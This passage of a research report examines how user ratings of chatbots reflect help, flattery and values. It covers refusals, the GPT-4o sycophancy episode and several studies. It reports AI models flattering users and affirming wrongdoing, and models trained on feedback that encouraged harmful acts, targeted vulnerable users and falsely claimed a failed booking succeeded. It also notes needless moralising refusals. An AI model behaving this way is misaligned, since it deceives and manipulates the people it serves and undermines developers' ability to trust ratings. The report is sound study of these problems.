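A vote against an ethical refusal could mean that the user thinks the request was acceptable and the chatbot has the wrong values. The user might also accept the decision but resent how the chatbot expressed it, or simply want the help. All three reasons probably contribute, and existing studies only partly separate them.

The evidence from Nahar and colleagues best supports the explanation that users rate refusals poorly because they get no help, since the refusals in that study contained no moral claim. Lack of help can't easily explain why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in the arena, because both leave the user without an answer. But the two kinds of refusal were responses to different questions. When one model refused to write a story on ethical grounds, the user may have seen the other model write it, whereas a user who asked for today's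 gold price may have seen the other model only guess.

How a model refuses could explain some of the difference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in a way that shifts the blame onto the user. People who asked an innocent question have good reason to resent that. In Kireyev's data for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lost the model 16.6 points and long ones 9.6. This fits the explanation, but longer refusals may also contain more help.

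Users penalised refusals somewhat less when the request was clearly harmful, which is the best evidence that values matter. Yet even those refusals lost far more often than they won. Either most voters thought such requests were acceptable, or they were voting on something other than right and wrong.

A better experiment would keep the request the same and change one part of the refusal at a time. The chatbot could tell the woman that it won't help her unlock the phone because that would be wrong, or that it can't because it doesn't know how. It could give the moral reason politely or with a lecture, and with or without an offer to help her prepare for a conversation with her partner. If she disliked every version equally, the likely cause would be the lack of help. If only the lecture made her angrier, she would be reacting to how the chatbot gave its reason. If she objected to the moral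 reason even when the chatbot gave it politely, she might be rejecting the value, and researchers could ask her directly whether the chatbot should help other people unlock their partners' phones.

### The asker is an interested party

The woman wants to get into her partner's phone, so she has a stake in the outcome even if her moral objection to the refusal is sincere. Her partner would be the one harmed if the chatbot helped her, but only she can rate its answer. It would be useful to ask her whether the chatbot should help him unlock her phone. If she says no, her objection probably reflects her interests more than her principles.

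Other people who ask the same question get the same answer. Suppose that 1,000 people ask how to get past a phone's lock screen, of whom 950 have forgotten their own code and 50 want to spy on someone. A refusal would disappoint all 1,000, so their votes would favour an answer. User ratings don't measure how badly an answer could hurt someone else, so the votes would be the same whether the 50 wanted to read a few messages or track down a partner who had fled from violence. Pasch similarly argues that a refusal may protect vulnerable users, such as minors, even though most users dislike it.

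But the 950 have a fair complaint, because they know their purpose is innocent, the chatbot doesn't, and they go without an answer when it refuses. The asker is often the best judge of whether a refusal was needless when the request puts nobody else at risk, as with many of the jokes and video-game questions in the arena. If the answer might harm other people, developers also need those people's judgement and would have to seek it out.

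## How users judge agreement and flattery

Users can give a refusal a bad rating without rejecting the system's values, and they can also give an agreeable answer a good rating without endorsing those values. Suppose the woman asks about her partner's phone again, and the chatbot tells her that after all she has been through, she has every right to look. She gives it a thumbs-up. She may share the chatbot's view of privacy, or she may be glad that someone is on her side. She might give the same rating to a chatbot that tells everyone what they hope to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted.

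### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

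Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their reports didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

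The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained publicly, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also been watching usage and internal signals over the weekend, so the complaints may not have been its only reason for acting.

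The private ratings had favoured the update, but the public reaction condemned it. Both could be accurate. As with moral questions in the arena, a few terrible answers hardly change an average, and a user whom the chatbot has encouraged in a delusion might even be among the most satisfied. Users may also tire of flattery, enjoying the first compliment but distrusting the twentieth. And people who see a screenshot judge the flattery as outsiders. They can see that a business plan is bad, while the man who wrote it has a reason to like the chatbot's praise. OpenAI's two statements gave no figures that could distinguish between these explanations.

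Public reaction was the better guide in April, but it isn't always. Many users also protested that August, when GPT-5, which was less warm, replaced the flattering model.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite volunteers to try some models early and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to count users' long-term satisfaction more heavily, though users can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

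OpenAI also promised to let users customise ChatGPT more, which could make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages written to invite undue agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

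### How training strengthens a slight preference

Users don't need to like flattery very much for training to produce a flatterer. During reinforcement learning, developers usually also penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. If r(y) is the score of an answer y and λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y) / λ)

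Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of pairs, and the answers are otherwise the same. With β at 1, the preference-model formula then scores agreeing answers 0.20 higher than the others. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time. If λ is 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time.

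*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's tendency to endorse users. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of change depends on the covariance, across the original model's answers, between endorsing the user and earning a high reward. Early in training, the model will endorse users more if answers that endorse the user score higher on average than answers that don't. Endorsing answers could score higher simply because users are often right, and the model could still learn to agree with them when they are wrong.

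Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had shown that training on user feedback could have much more extreme effects. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every case. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, to agree with extreme political views, and to claim that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed.

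At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Because this was unrealistic, the researchers repeated the therapy-style conversations with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible, and encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. Almost all responses to a survey of its users would have been reassuring. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were also reassuring, as the model scored about the same on them as before training.

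The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were not very effective. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

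The study used only simulated users, which were designed to reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues argue that the danger is real as long as a small minority of people would do the same. The simulation could not confirm this, but Meta has since trained models on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used the heart emoji that people could attach to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The team trained a reward model to predict these "Love" reactions, then trained chatbots on its scores together with scores for helpfulness and safety.

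In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the chatbot that gave the most weight to heart reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye for no reason, because users often added a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn.

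The reward model had predicted approval very well, with scores that had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes lowered its scores for justified refusals. Han and colleagues' experiment confirms that real approval can pull a model away from other goals. It doesn't confirm Williams and colleagues' most alarming finding, because Han's team compared kinds of conversation and did not examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

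Training a chatbot too hard for predicted approval can reduce users' interest. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot. The twelfth version scored higher than its predecessor with a reward model on 70.7% of user prompts, but a measure of users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers then treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

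The fullest evidence on how people rate flattering advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The test had three parts:

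- 3,027 general requests for advice, on which the models' rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had found the poster at fault, of which the models affirmed 51% on average
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deception or forging a signature, on which the models' rate was 47%

*AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a forum poster who left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the poster "commendable" for looking for a bin. The most popular human replies said that visitors should take their rubbish home.

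The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points, since the human rate on the forum cases was zero by design and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. If so, the models' rate for general advice would be about 87%. The rates for general advice and harmful acts also exclude replies that neither affirmed nor criticised the user. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts got a reply that did either, so explicit affirmations made up roughly a tenth of all replies to them. On the forum cases, the models could err only by being too lenient, because Cheng and colleagues included no posters whom the community had cleared.

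The team then ran three preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance, on a total of 2,405 US participants. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four forum disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the average ratings differed between the affirming and critical conditions.

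| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

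Yet participants rated the affirming answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the model's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A warm tone did not change how right they felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Participants rated a reply higher when Cheng and colleagues told them a human had written it than when they thought it came from an AI system, but its effect on their judgement was about the same.

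The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives slightly different figures from the published version: 50% for the overall difference from humans and 47% for the difference on general advice. The rates for the forum cases and the harmful acts are the same in both. The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the published version added the experiment that varied the stated source.

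These results suggest that many participants believed the flattery they rated highly, since they came away surer that they were right. If the woman is persuaded by an answer saying she is entitled to look through the phone, and gives it a thumbs-up, her rating may well reflect a sincere moral judgement. But the answer helped to produce that judgement, so the rating isn't an independent check on the answer. A developer could get more independent evidence by asking for her view before she reads the answer, or by showing the answer to people with no stake in the quarrel.

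The experiments compared affirmation with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as support. An experiment with 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had talked to the neutral one. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but the second suggests that one flattering conversation has narrower effects than the first might imply.

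In the live chats, too, nobody established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and it would be reasonable for them to become more confident and less willing to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem to the extent that one accepts the forum's verdicts.

### Whether people notice

Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in Cheng's research seemed unable to tell when a chatbot was being overly agreeable. People who don't recognise flattery may not take it into account when they rate an answer. The chatbots rarely said outright that the user was right. For example, when a man asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

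People notice obvious flattery. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots set up to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than others. They tended to trust a chatbot less if they found it obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more if they found it excited (0.24 and 0.25). Training a model on users' ratings might therefore remove the obsequiousness but keep the enthusiastic agreement.

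Warning people about flattery doesn't seem to protect them from its influence either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but it had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ratings fell even though the chatbot stayed the same, so a fall in ratings is weak evidence that a chatbot has become less harmful.

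### How much people prefer agreement

OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers have good reason to collect ratings and not to ignore thousands of complaints about one kind of answer. But thumbs-down ratings don't help much in detecting sycophancy, because a flattered user has little reason to complain. A developer can use them to find faults without treating every thumbs-up as a success.

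People's preference for agreement is weaker than the GPT-4o story might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model score answers in three sets of human comparisons from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, and the two answers scored equally in the rest. This gap of 8.6 percentage points compares with 10.6 in a set of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

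Agreement is often the right response, so the researchers also labelled whether each user's claim was valid. They conclude that people often prefer validation where it is appropriate, as with a true factual claim. Moral claims in the arena were an exception, because the gap in favour of agreeable answers rose to 23.4 points when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. A language model labelled the moral claims, and people could dispute many of its labels of invalidity. If the labels are roughly right, though, the arena's voters were most inclined to reward agreement in cases where a moral evaluation depends on voters resisting it.

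The setting may explain the contrast, since only the Community Alignment annotators had instructions to talk about values. But the two sets also differ in their questions and answers, so researchers would have to show both groups the same pairs to know how much the instructions contributed.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides stronger evidence against the idea that users generally want flattery. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up closer together than people who had decided without AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict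 the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Other participants, given a version that Conlon and Schwardmann had instructed to be even more sycophantic, rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming model, but the alternative was a model that told them they were wrong, so the two findings may be compatible. People may like about as much agreement as current chatbots provide and dislike much more or much less. If so, training on ratings wouldn't make chatbots ever more flattering, but it wouldn't reduce their flattery to that of a frank adviser either. The tasks also differed, and people have more reason to want support when defending their conduct in a quarrel than when dividing money with a stranger.

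### Comfort as a legitimate wish

Someone in distress may want comfort more than a judgment, and it would be odd to call a chatbot's values bad for providing it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some feared that it would validate harmful ideas. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy altogether.

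Ibrahim and Hafner's team found a similar wish in a more controlled setting. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In another of the team's experiments, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support but no better for practical advice and new perspectives. People who approve of a chatbot for these reasons aren't endorsing its moral judgement.

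It is reasonable for users to want comfort, but a chatbot can give it without saying that they did nothing wrong. It could tell the woman that suspicion is miserable to live with and still advise her to leave the phone alone. Cinoo Lee, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, suggested to O'Brien that a chatbot could validate how people feel and also ask what the other person might be feeling. The experiment that varied tone offers some support for this approach, because warmth itself did not make participants more certain that they were right. It leaves open whether users would rate a warm but frank answer as highly as a warm and flattering one.

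The harm from comforting answers also depends on the person. One user in Noshin's study had health anxiety and asked ChatGPT for statistics about illnesses. ChatGPT supplied them without question, which made the anxiety worse. The user later wished that the chatbot had pushed back.

### The choice of human standard

Sycophancy means agreeing more than is warranted, so measuring it requires a standard for how much agreement is warranted. Cheng and colleagues relied partly on forum verdicts, which reflect the norms of one mostly American community rather than moral truth. They acknowledge this and report that their findings held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead, though crowdworkers can share the forum's biases. The more important finding for interpreting user ratings, that people rate affirming answers higher in quality, doesn't depend on the forum being right.

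The biologist Shaoshuai Meng raised a different objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepted that rewarding models for user satisfaction can bias them towards agreement, but questioned the human side of the comparison. In a passage quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng pointed out that people are often sycophantic too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how they behave in real relationships. A friend who hears about the partner's phone will probably be gentler than a stranger on Reddit. Meng also warned that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

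In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human standard is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen third parties with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as neutral and objective. They left open whether friends' answers would be closer to the chatbots' or further away.

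Their choice makes most sense when people treat the chatbot as impartial. In the experiment that varied the stated source, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its flattery. When a friend says "of course you should look", the woman can allow for the friend's loyalty. Conlon and Schwardmann think people make a similar allowance for chatbots on average, and found that people who used AI at least weekly were drawn further from their initial leanings than less frequent users. Someone who rarely uses a chatbot and thinks it is neutral may make no allowance, and would have little reason to rate its advice badly.

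## Approval at the time and judgement on reflection

Suppose the woman takes the flattering chatbot's advice, reads her partner's messages, and finds that he was planning a surprise party for her birthday. She gave the advice a thumbs-up, but she may now wish the chatbot had talked her out of it. Her new view is her judgement on reflection, which is what a person thinks of an answer after acting on it or learning more.

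A user's later view may be a better guide to her values because she is calmer and knows what happened. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems, cites arguments from political philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment that informed, deliberate judgements are better than immediate ones. For example, many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect. The paper suggests showing users a summary of their past month and asking them to say, after some thought, how well it matches their goals.

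Later judgements have weaknesses too. If the woman had found proof of an affair, she might have been grateful for the same advice. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes people who made decisions with an AI system's recommendations. They were confident before they saw the outcome, but afterwards their satisfaction ratings split evenly between positive and negative. The researchers suggest that participants were satisfied when things went well and blamed the AI when they didn't. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that found people also tend to value an option more once they have chosen it, especially if they were unsure at first. The woman may therefore persuade herself that she was right to read the messages.

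### When the outcome is a matter of fact

Hindsight is most useful when it reveals a fact that the chatbot could not influence. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of one of two chatbots, both trained from the same small model on feedback from simulated customers. The simulated customers gave feedback to one chatbot straight after the conversation, and to the other only after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision.

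Each human participant had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot which products met it. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret |
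|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot trained on immediate feedback can get better ratings by raising customers' hopes, and in their tests such training encouraged false claims about products. A chatbot's claims about a screen don't change its resolution, so good feedback is harder to get by deception when the feedback takes the outcome into account.

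Moral advice often has no such outcome. If the woman reads the messages, she can find out whether her partner was unfaithful, but not whether it was right to read them.

### Conversations that users might regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to act in ways they would later regret. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or leads to value judgements or actions that don't fit the person's own values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for three kinds of disempowerment:

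- reality distortion, as when Claude confirms a user's unfounded belief that relatives are spying on them
- value judgement distortion, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person
- action distortion, as when a user lets Claude write a break-up message and sends it unchanged

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings in a validation check were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient for a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match, and the later comparison of user ratings depends on distinguishing them.

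Anthropic reports severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom challenged the answers.

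A flagged conversation wasn't necessarily harmful. The "moderate" level for value judgements includes conversations in which Claude becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, so a person who regularly asked for moral verdicts could have their conversations flagged even if the verdicts were wise.

### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than interactions overall, and this held across topics. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rate flattering advice more highly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that it could also mean many people want to defer to someone else.

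The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. When users appeared to have acted against their own values or made value judgements that weren't their own, the share of thumbs-up was well below the baseline. In the December sample, some of these users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above the baseline. These users told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and most of those in the December sample still expressed those beliefs, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships.

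Anthropic describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. The data support a weaker claim, because they compare different conversations and don't follow the same users over time. The method also accounts for part of the contrast. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify distorted actions and value judgements, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly from statements of agreement, which tend to come from satisfied users.

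The result for false beliefs still shows a limit of relying on people's later judgement, because a person who never discovers that a belief is false has no reason to regret acting on it. If a chatbot wrongly convinces the woman that her partner is a narcissist and she leaves him, she may be grateful for years.

The ratings also can't show which answers users liked, because each rating applied to a whole conversation, which could run to dozens of exchanges. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. The sample is also subject to a selection effect, and Anthropic thinks it probably over-represents both very good and very bad conversations. Its make-up may also have changed over time. Flagged interactions became more common during the period, but one possible reason is that the models improved and users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

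Signs of actual distortion were rare. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

### What a preference model rewards

If users like these answers, a preference model trained on human choices might reward them. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers and kept the 360 most effective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose the best from larger and larger groups. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, it would have chosen them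 more often as the groups grew.

The rate barely changed. The preference model therefore didn't show the tendency found in the raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct it either, and it sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available. The conversations were artificial, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such random errors could have hidden a real preference in either direction.

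### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to study reflection is to have people rate the same answer twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that does this in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. The extension asked for a rating when someone used a chatbot for one of nine everyday purposes, such as shopping, travel or relationship advice. If the person later opened an email on the same topic with enough words in common, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a new rating. The email was only a sign that they might have acted on the answer.

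Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings rose or fell, with the average change on a five-point scale.

| Quality rated | Rose | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
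| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that result is fragile. With five independent tests, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will give a p-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. Ratings that start near the top of the scale also have more room to fall than to rise. The study had no comparison group that rated answers again without a related email, so it can't separate the effect of later events from ordinary inconsistency.

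Interviews gave clearer evidence of why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, based on ChatGPT's description, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another found a recipe confusing and got less food from it than expected, though she hadn't rated that conversation through the extension. She also said the repeated survey questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, so the surveys themselves may have influenced people.

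These examples concern facts and usefulness more than values. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, and relationship advice was rare. The question closest to a moral one was about harm, and all 15 ratings that changed moved towards more harm. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether later ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have predicted it.

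### When the chatbot shapes the later judgement

Even a calm and well-informed later judgement may be influenced by the chatbot. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, chatted with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again.

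For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's mind. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, citing factors such as the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, citing factors such as foreseeable harm. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again. The table gives their average ratings. Only 26 of them had rated any of the discussed acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

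| Chatbot's aim | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both shifts were larger two weeks after the chat than immediately after it, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that the shifts lasted is therefore stronger than the evidence that they grew.

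Some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to move towards the average when people rate again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing persuaded ratings with control ratings that started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the chat, only the persuaded ratings had changed, which is good evidence that the chatbot caused the initial shift. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in control ratings makes it harder to say how much of the lenient shift at two weeks was due to the chatbot.

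The title's claim about "moral values" is also broader than the evidence. Participants changed their ratings of particular acts, all chosen because people in a pilot study had found them moderately wrong. Participants' views on how severely to punish the people involved changed less consistently.

Participants rated the persuading and control chatbots about equally likable and convincing, with no significant difference on either question. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings don't establish this, because someone can notice persuasion and still like the persuader, and it is unclear what "convincing" meant for a chat about pets. But a developer who relied on these ratings would have had no warning that one of the chatbots was changing people's moral judgements.

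The experiment casts doubt on the idea that reflection settles whether advice was good. Suppose the woman at first thinks reading a partner's messages is seriously wrong, and a chatbot persuades her that it is a minor fault. If she approves of its advice two weeks later, she may be applying the standard it gave her. She could have changed her mind for good reasons, since the chatbot in the experiment raised relevant points and asked people to explain their views. But it chose its arguments to move the rating in a required direction, and would have argued the other way if the participant had started on the other side of 5.

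Kanwal and Tran include this difficulty in their definition of alignment. They require that a person, looking back, should not be too dissatisfied with what happened:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied those preferences make them with τ, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. In this model, the AI system's actions influence the person's preferences at every step, so the system could meet the requirement by giving advice that the woman will be glad of, or by changing her preferences until she is glad of the advice it gave. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and a requirement that people's beliefs rest on good evidence.

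Kanwal and Tran don't think AI systems can avoid influencing people's preferences altogether. Carroll and colleagues had proposed letting an AI system act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often prevent the system from acting at all. For example, a version of the woman who values certainty and a version who values privacy might never agree on any advice about the phone.

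Researchers could still measure how much a later judgement depends on the chatbot. They could take people with similar initial views, randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for looking or one that argues against it, and ask for their judgements again after they have talked to friends and had time to think. If the two groups still disagreed, their later approval would partly reflect which chatbot they were assigned. If they agreed, reflection would have removed at least the difference in the two chatbots' effects, and the shared view would be better evidence of what people value.

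## Comparison with human preference studies

Volunteered ratings may not represent most users, so researchers can instead recruit people for a preference study, in which participants compare or rate chatbot answers. The researchers choose who takes part, what they see and which questions they must answer. They have much less control over these things when users volunteer feedback through a button. But study participants usually don't face the consequences of the advice they rate.

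### How PRISM works

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large study of this kind. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

The researchers recruited groups in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and spread the remaining places across other regions. All participants had to rate answers, so the results include people who would never click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The results still leave out people who don't speak English or don't do paid online tasks, and the sample as a whole was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

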